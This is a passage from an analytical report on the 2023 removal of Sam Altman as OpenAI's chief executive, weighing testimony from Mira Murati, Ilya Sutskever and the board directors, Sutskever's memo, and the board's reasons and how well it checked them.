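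It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether it had, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "But back then, I thought I knew it," he said. So the episode is evidence that Altman gave Murati false information about a safety review, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI released the model without one. Murati's call to Kwon may have prevented that, or there may never have been much risk of it.

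Murati described her concerns as "completely management related" rather than as a dispute about safety. She said she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and "not undermine my ability to do my job". Field thinks her documents mostly confuse her own story, and it does sound odd to call a false statement about a safety review a management problem. But it makes some sense given her job. She had to get models ready for release, and she couldn't do that properly if she had to check with the lawyers whenever Altman told her what they had decided.

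One of Murati's reported remarks is harder to reconcile with her testimony. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, cites an Atlantic article by Karen Hao reporting that Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". This is a much broader judgement than a complaint about muddled instructions, though the quotation is second-hand. She could have held both views, since someone can think that a chief executive is too unreliable to be in charge of AGI without thinking that any of the company's current products is dangerous.

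### The human-resources meetings

Sutskever's memo also had a section called "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". It discussed meetings between Murati and Altman that Diane Yoon, a human-resources executive, had attended.

According to Keach Hagey, Murati raised some of her concerns with Altman months before she spoke to the directors. He responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings for weeks, until Murati told him she did not plan to share her feedback with the board.

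If Hagey is right about how the meetings ended, Altman knew that Murati might go to the directors and was relieved to hear that she wouldn't. That would fit the directors' complaint that he resisted oversight. But he could also have had good reasons for inviting Yoon. Companies often bring in human resources when two senior people don't get along, and a third person can protect both of them. Murati kept her job and her title, and even the memo called the retaliation "subtle".

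Murati could easily have taken the meetings as a warning, whatever Altman intended. She had criticised her boss in private, and he had responded by bringing another executive to them, who presumably worked for him.

Yoon could have told the directors what the meetings were like. Sutskever testified that he never spoke to her because it "didn't occur to me", and he did not recall discussing with other directors whether to approach her or anyone else named in the memo.

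### How many executives complained

Murati told the directors that Altman's management style had caused dysfunction for years, according to TBPN Digest. She also said that Brockman got around her authority by going straight to Altman. She had little hope of solving this herself, because Brockman chaired the board that supervised her boss.

The digest is a weak source, but better ones support its main point. Reece (2025) quotes Hagey's book as saying that Murati gave the board "some of the most detailed evidence of Altman's management failings". According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Hagey based her account on dozens of interviews with insiders. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever said had materially advanced the board's own concerns.

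The Washington Post published the harshest description of the complaints three weeks after the dismissal. The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster* summarises it. Two people familiar with the situation said that multiple senior employees had complained of "psychological abuse", and that the complaints were a key factor in Altman's removal. The board then investigated his behaviour and concluded that he would be too difficult to manage.

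WilmerHale found that the board acted without a full inquiry, so "investigated" is probably too strong a word. Both accounts can be right if the investigation consisted of private conversations and a request for screenshots.

"Psychological abuse" is a serious but vague charge that could mean anything from deliberate cruelty to the strain of working for someone whose instructions keep changing. Murati's complaints on the record, about chaos, contradictory messages and a boss who undermined her, are much milder. They would explain why she found the job exhausting, but most people would not call them abuse.

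Fewer people may have complained than "multiple senior employees" suggests. In her May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that two executives had told the directors about their experiences with Altman, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and sent evidence of him "lying and being manipulative in different situations". She did not name them, but they were almost certainly Murati and Sutskever. The Post's sources may have been talking about the same two people.

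| Who complained | To whom | How | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Altman | A written list in September 2022, and further feedback in 2023 | Changing priorities, and Altman failing to bring his concerns to her |
| Murati | Independent directors | Private conversations in autumn 2023 | Years of dysfunction, and Brockman going around her |
| Sutskever | Independent directors | Private conversations, then memos | Lying, undermining executives and setting them against each other |
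| Unnamed senior employees, perhaps the same two | The board | Not publicly known | "Psychological abuse" |

Only two executives have been publicly identified as bringing complaints to the directors, though there may have been others. In his memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors speak to several more employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. They were possible witnesses, and it would be wrong to count them as critics of Altman.

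Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and helped to found Anthropic, also described Altman's tactics as "psychological abuse", according to Nolan, who cites Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Their complaint was separate and about three years older, so it does not add to the number of executives who approached the board in 2023. It gives some support to the idea of a long-standing pattern, although the Amodeis now compete with Altman.

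Sutskever had taken much of his information from Murati, including the GPT-4 Turbo story, so the directors did not have two independent sources on those points.

### Whether these were ordinary management faults

At the trial, Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty. A milder defence is that he changed his mind, put off hard decisions and told people what they wanted to hear, as many founders do. A board that hears this about a successful chief executive would usually get him a coach or a strong deputy before considering firing him.

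Murati offers the best evidence for this defence. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. Her name came first on a letter in which more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. If the executive with the most detailed complaints about Altman still wanted him in charge, his faults may have been tolerable.

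The letter is weaker evidence than it looks. The Daily Beast relays reports of social pressure to sign it, and experienced employees also had a financial motive, since Altman's departure might have stopped them from selling their shares. Most signatories had presumably never seen the directors' evidence. Murati had, but she has said she supported Altman partly because of the state of the company that weekend. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". That was a good reason to want Altman back, but it has little to do with whether he had been honest.

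WilmerHale's inquiry also doesn't settle whether Altman's faults were ordinary. It found that his conduct did not require removal, which is consistent with that view. But according to Techzine, the inquiry closed without clear findings on his integrity, and six people involved in it said it seemed designed to limit transparency.

Most of what Murati wrote in 2022 looks ordinary. The GPT-4 Turbo statement is different, because a chief executive who misreports what the lawyers have said about a safety review can lead his staff to skip it. If Altman had misunderstood Kwon, a firm warning would have been enough, but if he knew Kwon had said no such thing, the misstatement was serious even though no harm came of it. The directors needed to find out which it was, and they could have started by asking Kwon.

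### Why the executives spoke in private

Murati and Sutskever both worked for Altman while criticising him. He could dismiss them or, more easily, stop including them in decisions. Human resources was unlikely to help Murati after the meetings with Yoon.

Complaining to the full board was not much safer. Altman and Brockman were both directors, so they would normally have seen a formal complaint addressed to the whole board, and some of Murati's complaints were about Brockman. OpenAI did not yet have a whistleblower hotline. No formal complaint from either executive has come to light, and it is hard to see where they would have sent one. Their remaining option was to talk privately with the independent directors.

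A good procedure might have helped everyone, including Altman. An outside lawyer could have taken statements from Murati, Kwon and Yoon, and then asked Altman for his side. But Altman would still have known at once that Murati had told the directors about his GPT-4 Turbo statement, because he had made it to her. The directors could protect her fully only by not raising the matter with him, which would have prevented them from finding out whether he had an innocent explanation.

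According to the passage that Reece quotes, the directors had counted on Murati to calm the staff, and they felt they could not reveal that she had given them the evidence. When employees demanded reasons for the firing, the board could not describe some of its best evidence without exposing her.

### The dispute over Murati's role

Murati's part in the dismissal became public in March 2024, when The New York Times identified her and Sutskever as important sources of the board's concerns. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, the board had in part "seized upon" her criticism to force Altman out. Zvi thought the Times article looked like a leak from at least one former director. If so, the source had a motive, since the old board had taken most of the blame for the crisis and would have wanted others to share it.

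Murati strongly denied the report, saying she had not approached the board to get Altman fired and had not supported its decision. In a message to staff, she said individual directors had asked her for feedback about Altman and she had told them only things he already knew.

She denied starting the conversations with directors or wanting Altman removed, but she did not deny speaking to them or criticising him to them. Her 2022 document supports part of her defence, because Altman had apparently seen many of her criticisms in writing. By 2026 she was more open about her role. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that she told The New Yorker she had shared what she was seeing with the board.

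Toner went further in 2024, saying the two executives had told directors that Altman was not the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI and that they did not believe he would change. Anyone who tells a board this should expect it to consider replacing the chief executive. But Murati might have hoped for something less drastic, such as closer supervision of Altman or a clear limit on Brockman's authority. It is unclear whether any director asked her directly in those first conversations if she wanted Altman to go.

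Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after Altman's dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in it. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see who would prevail and didn't realize that she could determine the outcome herself.

Murati described the same days very differently at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. According to a Chinese summary of her remarks, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), she said she had known at every point that she had to provide stability and hold the team together. She thought OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly.

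Both women are defending what they did. Toner lost her seat on the board after relying on an executive who then publicly opposed her, and Murati has to explain why she helped reverse a decision that her own evidence had helped bring about. Their accounts conflict more about what Murati wanted the directors to do with her criticism of Altman than about what she told them. She very probably gave them serious and sincere criticism, but the evidence that she wanted them to fire him is much weaker and comes mainly from people who had already decided to do so.

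## Ilya Sutskever's changing position

Mira Murati had evidence against Altman but could not vote to remove him. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sat on the nonprofit board, and the three independent directors could not remove Altman without him. Altman seems to have counted on Sutskever's support until shortly before the firing, but Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Either he turned against Altman long before most people noticed, or he misremembers the timing.

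### A founder and an ally

Sutskever helped pioneer modern AI and joined OpenAI at the start, in 2015. Musk played a big part in persuading him to join, according to Fortune (2023). WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever turned down a Google offer worth $6 million a year to do so. He was especially close to Brockman, who testified that the two were "joined at the hip". In 2019 Sutskever officiated at Brockman's wedding in OpenAI's office, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

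Sutskever also supported OpenAI's move to become a for-profit. He told the court that the company needed "a lot of dollars" to build a computer as big as the human brain, that its efforts to raise donations had only partly succeeded, and that there was a consensus for becoming a for-profit. He compared the difference that more computing power made to the difference between "an ant and a cat".

The day after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever and Altman disagreed over how quickly to commercialise AI products and how to reduce the harm they might do. That may well be right, but it is too simple to describe Sutskever as a scientist who resisted commerce, since a researcher can want investors' money and still think that the products are coming out too fast.

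In early 2023 Sutskever still seemed to side with his fellow founders. The previous summer he had joined Altman and Brockman in arguing that Zilis should stay on the board. The search for new directors remained deadlocked, even though his vote could have broken the deadlock. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) includes a photograph of him and Altman speaking together at Tel Aviv University on 5 June.

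### What he thought and what he showed

Sutskever gave the figure of "at least a year" in his October 2025 deposition and confirmed it at the trial on 11 May 2026. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he also said he had talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman.

That article's headline probably overstates what Sutskever did. In the deposition, he rejected the word "planning" and said he had collected screenshots after the independent directors asked for them. By that account, he thought about removing Altman for a year or more but assembled most of the evidence in a much shorter time.

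Sutskever dated his doubts from memory, which failed him on several other points, including which directors had left the board. People who make a major decision tend to remember their doubts as older and firmer than they were. A long period of reflection also makes him look less impulsive, which he might welcome after criticising the board for rushing.

Sutskever had a strong financial reason not to damage Altman. At the trial he disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025. Musk's lawyers asked the court to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake. The judge refused but gave both sides extra freedom in questioning him. To protect his investment, he could have said that he had acted in a hurry on bad information and had never really doubted Altman before.

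| When | What colleagues could see | What he was thinking or saying in private |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Sided with Altman and Brockman over Zilis | No known doubts about Altman |
| By November 2022 | Chief scientist and director under Altman | Considering Altman's removal, by his own account |
| June 2023 | Spoke alongside Altman in Tel Aviv | Waiting for a board less friendly to Altman |
| July 2023 | Announced the Superalignment team | Expecting AGI soon, and afraid of it |
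| Before late October 2023 | Still took part in executives' discussions | Told Toner about his concerns |
| October 2023 | Unhappy about Pachocki's promotion, and told Altman he supported Toner's exit | Discussing Altman with the independent directors |

Sutskever's approach to Toner was his first known step beyond talking with Murati. In video testimony that Ortutay and O'Brien describe, Toner called it a starting point for the decision to oust Altman. Sutskever was taking a risk, because he and Toner had had little contact in 2023. If she had told Altman about the conversation, Sutskever might have lost his job and the directors would have lost their fourth vote.

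The approach almost certainly came before the October quarrel over Toner's paper. Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview, reported by Hetzner, that the directors were already discussing Altman when that dispute broke out. If the four had been whispering "for months," as the Star-Advertiser stated, the approach would have come even earlier, perhaps in the summer.

This order of events makes his behaviour in October look odd, because he told Altman at least once that he supported removing Toner, when he had apparently already confided in her about Altman. He may have meant it, since he disliked the paper and could have wanted both her and Altman gone. Or he may have gone along with Altman to avoid giving himself away. He certainly saw a need for secrecy, as he testified that if Altman had learned of the directors' discussions, he would have found a way to make them disappear.

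Altman had good reason to think that Sutskever still supported him. If Sutskever's testimony is even roughly accurate, his opinion of Altman had probably changed by late 2022. He became willing to act on it in the autumn of 2023, and even then only a few people knew.

### The Superalignment team and the fear of AGI

In July 2023 Sutskever and Jan Leike, a fellow researcher, announced the Superalignment team. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The team was to work out how to do this for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Fortune reported the day after the dismissal that, in the announcement, Sutskever and Leike said superintelligence could help "solve many of the world's most important problems", but warned that it could also disempower humanity. Sutskever told Technology Review that it was "obviously important that any superintelligence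 anyone builds does not go rogue".

Sutskever had previously worked mostly on making AI more capable, but now spent half his time on safety, according to Karen Hao's article in The Atlantic, excerpted in Briefly's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*. He had long thought AGI was inevitable and had come to think it was imminent.

In a 2023 meeting, Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. He answered that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI, and that nobody would have to go in. He reasoned that governments everywhere would want the technology so badly that the scientists behind it would need protection, according to Fortune (2025).

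The bunker shows that Sutskever worried about people fighting over AGI as well as about the machines themselves. He had earlier disliked Musk's push for a controlling stake in OpenAI, in the company's first years. At the trial he said it "just felt aggressive to me".

By the autumn Sutskever was applying this concern to Altman. He told three board members, presumably the independent directors, that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the remark from Hao's reporting and places it shortly before the dismissal.

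This is the strongest evidence that fear of AGI motivated Sutskever, because it links that fear to Altman. But it doesn't explain why he considered Altman unsuitable. He might have thought Altman too reckless, too fond of power or too dishonest, and the rest of the evidence points mostly to dishonesty.

Fear of AGI alone is a weak explanation for why Sutskever wanted Altman gone. Many people at OpenAI took the danger seriously and stayed loyal to Altman. Altman had also recently let Sutskever set up a prominent safety team and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's announcement in July 2023 would have looked to an outsider like evidence that the two men agreed.

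Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI failed to give the team the computing power it had promised. The refusals could plausibly have begun in the team's first months, which would have given Sutskever an example of a broken promise on the subject he cared about most. However, the complaint became public only in May 2024, after he had left. At the trial he praised the team's work as the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", and WIRED does not report him giving a shortage of computing power as a reason for the dismissal.

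Sutskever's views on who should control AGI seem to have softened since 2023. In the 2025 deposition he said his view "right now" was that the person in charge of it would most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing one would be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for someone like a saint to get the job. If he had been this resigned in 2023, he would have had less reason to think that replacing Altman would help.

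### Jakub Pachocki and the leadership of research

A more personal explanation is that Sutskever was losing his position. In October 2023 Altman promoted a researcher to the same level as Sutskever, who saw it as a slight, according to the Star-Advertiser. The researcher, who is unnamed in the article, was Jakub Pachocki, who had helped lead the work on GPT-4 and would later succeed Sutskever as chief scientist.

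The New York Times, in an article reprinted by the Star-Advertiser, cited two people who said Sutskever had then told several directors he might quit. The directors took this as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. His lawyer said it was "categorically false" that he had threatened to quit. These accounts could both be true if Sutskever said he was unhappy enough to leave without meaning it as a threat, and the directors understood it as one.

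The dispute had begun before the promotion. Zvi, summarising Keach Hagey's reporting, writes that Altman promised both Sutskever and Pachocki that they could direct OpenAI's research, and that the company lost months of productivity as a result. Sutskever described the same problem under oath, saying that Altman had told them "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". His memo to the directors listed the episode as an example of lying. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had perceived it as lying, his own lawyer objected and threatened to stop the questioning, and Sutskever never answered.

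Altman had a reasonable case for promoting Pachocki, because Sutskever was giving half his time to safety and somebody had to lead the research he was no longer doing. A chief executive who wants to keep two brilliant scientists may also encourage each of them more than he should. But if Altman told them both that they would be in charge, he created a conflict he would eventually have to settle against one of them.

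In the same memo, Sutskever complained about how Altman had handled a similar situation with Dario Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Amodei's conditions were unfair and faulted Altman for neither accepting them nor rejecting them outright, as he believed Altman should have. Amodei left in 2020, so the complaint was at least three years old when Sutskever wrote it down.

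The Amodei episode counts against the idea that Sutskever simply resented a rival, because he criticised the same indecision in a case where he thought the rival's demands were wrong. But he was hardly neutral in either case, since both concerned who would control research at a company he had helped to found. "I felt like I put my life into it," he told the court. People who feel that way about an organisation can find it hard to separate harm to themselves from harm to it.

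Zvi's summary dates Sutskever's wish to replace Altman from the double promise about research. This fits Sutskever's testimony only if the promises were made by late 2022, or if "started looking to replace" means he began taking practical steps. The second reading seems more likely. The October promotion came too late to have caused his doubts, and probably came after he first approached Toner, but it may have convinced him that waiting would leave him with less influence.

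### Whether he relied on Murati

Sutskever's own explanation was about honesty. WIRED reports that he told the court a company is badly placed to achieve a "grand goal" when its executives have wrong information. According to Reuters, those goals included creating safe AGI. His concerns about honesty and safety fit together fairly well, since a company that might build something dangerous has more need than most for its leaders to know what is true.

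Much of his information came from Murati, whom he had believed without checking. In the deposition he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He was speaking about the GPT-4 Turbo story, which he regretted having treated as fact when he had only heard it from someone else. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

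One could therefore argue that Murati's complaints turned him against Altman. The dates allow this, since she wrote down her criticisms in September 2022 and he says he was considering removing Altman by that November. If they were already confiding in each other then, she could have influenced him from the beginning. Two unhappy colleagues who talk for a year may also strengthen each other's suspicions by taking agreement as confirmation.

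However, Sutskever had his own reasons. He had heard firsthand what Altman said about research leadership, and he had watched the dispute with Amodei. According to two people who spoke to The New York Times, he also believed Altman was bad-mouthing the board to executives, though it is unclear how he came to believe this.

Altman may also have made his most damaging statement directly to Sutskever. In Zvi's summary of Hagey's account, Sutskever was the director to whom Altman made the disputed claim that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. If Hagey is right about who heard it, Sutskever could compare the claim with what McCauley said, and no longer needed Murati to tell him that Altman misreported people's opinions.

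That would also help explain why he supported Toner's removal and then voted alongside her within weeks. He may have supported it partly because he thought McCauley did. Once he learned that she didn't, he would have had reason to resent being used. This is a guess, and he did not describe his motives that way in his deposition.

It is hard to tell how much Murati influenced Sutskever's decision. Her screenshots made his case much easier to put to the directors, and her stories filled much of his memo, but he would probably have distrusted Altman without her. His statement that they had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" casts some doubt on Murati's denial that she supported the board's decision, though she could have discussed it without having decided that she wanted it to happen.

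### Why he acted in the autumn

Sutskever had doubted Altman since 2022 but did nothing until the second half of 2023. He said he had been waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which the departures of 2023 gave him.

This explains most of the long wait, but not why it continued after late March. The four board members who eventually removed Altman were already a majority by then, so if Sutskever was only waiting for enough votes, he could have approached Toner in the spring.

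Sutskever probably did not know that he had the votes. "Not obviously friendly" describes an impression, and he rarely spoke to Toner or McCauley, so he had to judge their loyalties from how they behaved as directors. He had more evidence about the board during 2023. Toner objected in April when Altman tried to push out D'Angelo, and D'Angelo asked awkward questions about the Startup Fund in the summer. By then a careful observer could have seen that at least these two were prepared to challenge Altman.

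Sutskever also had more to lose from a failed attempt to remove Altman than from waiting. Failure would have exposed him and probably Murati, and might have led Altman to fill the empty board seats with friends. Sutskever could wait as long as Altman thought of him as an ally.

Several of these causes together best explain the change. Distrust of Altman was probably the main motive, and Sutskever's expectation that AGI was close made the distrust seem urgent. The departures made removal possible. The conflict over Pachocki gave Sutskever a personal reason to stop waiting, because he was proud and saw it as a slight. But rank was probably not his only concern, since he was considering removal nearly a year before the promotion.

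### The Q* letter

Another theory is that Sutskever had seen a frightening breakthrough. On 22 November 2023, five days after the dismissal, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that several OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter about a powerful discovery that the researchers said could threaten humanity. The sources linked the discovery to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren and had made some researchers optimistic about further progress. Reuters had not seen the letter, which its sources described as one factor in a longer list of grievances.

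The Verge soon published a denial from a person familiar with the matter, who said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in Altman's dismissal. Both stories relied on anonymous sources.

Many readers were ready to believe the rumour of a secret discovery. Musk was publicly asking what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman, and a discovery was an obvious answer. Tech Policy Press called the speculation about a breakthrough "a marketing boost for the company" because it made OpenAI's products seem powerful and fearsome.

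The project seems to have been real, since Altman soon afterwards declined to comment on what he called an "unfortunate leak". But that doesn't show that the board received a letter about it, let alone that the letter changed Sutskever's mind. As chief scientist, he would have had little need for a letter to learn about important research at the company.

The theory also fits badly with Sutskever's sworn testimony, in which he dated his doubts to 2022 and explained his decision by Altman's conduct. WilmerHale's finding that neither product safety nor the pace of development led to the dismissal also counts against it. Some result in 2023 may have added to Sutskever's sense that AGI was near, but no one has produced good evidence that it was Q* or that it decided his vote.

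### The effective altruism messages

Sutskever probably didn't turn against Altman on 15 November after seeing executives' Slack messages about distancing OpenAI from effective altruism, as another early theory holds. The four directors voted the next day, and by then he had talked to the independent directors, collected screenshots at their request and written them a 52-page memo. He is unlikely to have done all that in one night, so the messages could at most have hardened a decision he had already made.

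On the morning of 16 November, Altman did not know that Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would vote to remove him. On 20 November, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his participation in the board's actions.

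## From private complaints to a majority for removal

The independent directors and Altman's unhappy executives mostly kept their complaints separate until the autumn of 2023, when the two groups began sharing them. The directors had worried about what he told the board, while Murati and Sutskever had talked to each other about how he treated his staff. By mid-November, Sutskever had written the directors a 52-page memo on Altman, and four of the six board members wanted to remove him.

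### The private talks

After approaching Toner, Sutskever discussed Altman with all three independent directors. Murati also spoke to directors. Outside directors often meet without the managers they supervise, because few people will criticise a chief executive who is in the room. OpenAI's talks were unusual because they included a senior executive but not Brockman, the chairman.

Some of the talks took place by video. Sutskever believed that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, so extra visits might have attracted attention. Keach Hagey's article in The Wall Street Journal mentions "secret video meetings", a phrase that Zvi thinks makes the directors sound like villains.

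Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which draws on Hagey's book, reports that the directors told Sutskever they were worried he might be a spy testing their loyalty. They had good reason to worry, because he had sided with Altman and Brockman over who should sit on the board and had at one point told Altman that he supported Toner's removal. Anything a director told him might have reached Altman.

According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" Altman's dishonesty. This is a much broader claim than that Altman misled his colleagues, and the directors had little support for it if it came only from Murati and Sutskever.

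### The request for screenshots

Sutskever had already told the directors that he thought Altman lied and set his executives against each other. They were concerned, and someone asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever thought D'Angelo had most likely asked, though it could have been all three directors together. By 2025 he didn't remember the date or exact wording of the request. He probably finished the memo in October or early November, since it covers the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on 6 November.

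D'Angelo's request for written evidence was sensible because messages written at the time are harder to dispute than someone's memory of them. Whether or not he intended it, the request also helped with the doubts about Sutskever. By giving three directors a long document that called his boss a liar, Sutskever had sent a costly signal, in the terms of Toner's paper, because he couldn't easily go back to being his boss's ally.

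Sutskever said he was "pretty careful" about what he included and wanted to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He was therefore arguing for a conclusion he had already reached, and nobody wrote a reply on Altman's behalf.

### What Sutskever wrote

On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He blamed this for a loss of trust and productivity, according to Ortutay and O'Brien.

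Most of what outsiders know about the rest of the memo comes from the questions that lawyers asked him in October 2025. They cited pages by the numbers stamped on the exhibit. If those numbers run without gaps, they show roughly where each part appeared in the memo.

| Page of 52 | Subject or heading | What Sutskever alleged | His source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Earlier jobs | Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, and the payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati |
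| 4 | "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" | Altman misreported what Jason Kwon, the senior legal executive, thought about a safety review | Murati, with her screenshots |
| 13 to 14 | "Pitting People Against Each Other" | Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati, and took no firm position when Dario Amodei wanted to run research and have Brockman fired | Murati for the story about Daniela Amodei; Sutskever was himself involved in the dispute with Dario Amodei |
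| From 21 | Jakub Pachocki | Altman lied, undermined Murati and Sutskever, and set Pachocki against Sutskever | Partly his own experience |
| From 37 | "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" | Altman retaliated after Murati criticised him | Murati, including a screenshot of her review of Altman |
| 43 | Texts between Altman and Brockman | Not public | Murati, as far as he could remember |

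Part of Sutskever's memo, the account of Pachocki, described a dispute that Sutskever had lived through. The deposition can make the whole memo seem like hearsay because OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, concentrated on passages where he was repeating what Murati had told him. The account of Pachocki could have filled up to 16 pages, nearly a third of the memo, since it started on about page 21 and the next part that Eddy asked about started on page 37. It could also have been much shorter, with other subjects in between.

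Sutskever sent the directors a similar memo criticising Brockman. At the deposition, Molo complained that he had learned of the memo only that day and had no copy. Sutskever's lawyer replied that press reports and one of the exhibits Molo had used mentioned it, and that Molo's side had never asked for it.

There are only hints about what the Brockman memo covered. Murati had complained that Brockman went around her, and Sutskever included the claim about Stripe in his memo on Altman. The directors were also preparing to remove Brockman from the board, and it is hard to judge their reasons without seeing what they had read about him.

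### How well Sutskever checked it

Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. Sutskever said he "fully believed" what she told him. The claim about Y Combinator shows how far some of the information had travelled. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said something to Murati about why Altman had left. Murati told Sutskever, and Sutskever wrote for the directors that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and setting people against each other. He never asked Lightcap about it. The story had passed through three people by the time the directors read it, and the events were more than four years old. (Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, publicly denied in 2024 that it had fired Altman.)

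The claim about Stripe also came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check it with Brockman, one of his closest friends. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon about the safety review either. He knew of no director who had spoken to Peter Welinder, an OpenAI executive he named as a witness.

Sutskever did not ask Brockman whether Stripe had fired him. When Eddy asked why he had not checked, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He did not mention secrecy, although that would have been a natural reason not to ask in November 2023.

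But Sutskever suggested at several points that the directors talk to other employees, such as McGrew and Ryder. He may have thought the memo gave them leads to follow, while they thought it was a finished case that he had checked. He later said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

The screenshots were better evidence than the stories, but they varied in value. Texts between Altman and Brockman would be about the best evidence of this kind, because they would show the two men's own words. Murati's review of Altman was her own opinion, so it could prove that she had complained earlier but not that her complaints were fair. Screenshots also leave out what people said before and after, and one of the people complaining had chosen these.

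Murati's sworn account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, which Harrison Dupré reports, matches the memo. Sutskever therefore seems to have passed on that story correctly, although he did nothing in 2023 to check whether it was true.

### Why the directors believed it

The directors answer that they did not depend on Sutskever's memo. In a video deposition quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner listed her reasons for removing Altman: problems with his honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes", and the concerns that two members of his inner management team had raised. Most of these reasons concern how he treated the board, which the directors had seen for themselves.

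What the directors read resembled their own experience of being given incorrect assurances about safety reviews and of opinions being misreported. They had also talked to Murati, so they could ask her about her accounts directly.

This makes some of the memo's claims more believable. If Altman had misled the board about one safety review, he was more likely to have misled Murati about another. But the directors could not tell from this why he had left Y Combinator or whether he had retaliated against Murati.

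Another way to check the directors' answer is to leave out everything that came only from Murati. The directors would still have had the wrong assurance about GPT-4, the test in India, the ownership of the Startup Fund, the calls about McCauley, and Altman's conflicting promises to Sutskever and Pachocki. That is still a substantial complaint about candour, but they would have lost most of the evidence about how Altman treated his executives.

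But the directors had known about the GPT-4 approvals and the India test for months without dismissing Altman. The new developments in the autumn were the calls about McCauley and the executives' accounts. Toner's testimony suggests that those accounts helped persuade the directors to act. If they did, their accuracy mattered a good deal.

The directors might reply that they had to decide only whether they could rely on what Altman would tell them next, not whether each story was true. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let a majority dismiss the chief executive without cause, and a board that depends on its chief executive for information can't work if it doesn't believe him. In her 2024 podcast interview, Toner called this "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board", as Hetzner reports.

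Zvi argues that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they are lying about what happened. They could also have been honest but mistaken about some things. Careful checking would have protected them against that.

### Secrecy or verification

Another reason for the directors not to check more widely was that Altman might find out. Sutskever kept the memo from him for this reason. Toner said in her podcast interview that the directors expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine the board if he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers.

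They had some grounds for this fear, because Altman had tried to remove Toner weeks earlier by talking to directors one at a time. The group also had no votes to spare, so the plan would fail if Altman won back a single member. The obvious person for him to try to persuade was Sutskever, who had known him longest and was close to Brockman.

Sutskever's memo or his testimony about it named six current employees who might have confirmed or corrected his claims: Kwon, Lightcap, McGrew, Ryder, Welinder and Diane Yoon, the human-resources executive. Suppose each had a one-in-ten chance of telling Altman. The chance that all six would keep quiet is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent, which leaves a 47 per cent chance of a leak. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the calculation shows how quickly the risk grows with each conversation, even when every witness is fairly discreet.

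Sutskever also worried about leaks, which he described only as "a generalized concern". He sent the memos using what Molo called a form of disappearing email, which Futurism identifies as a Gmail feature. Lawyers still had copies two years later.

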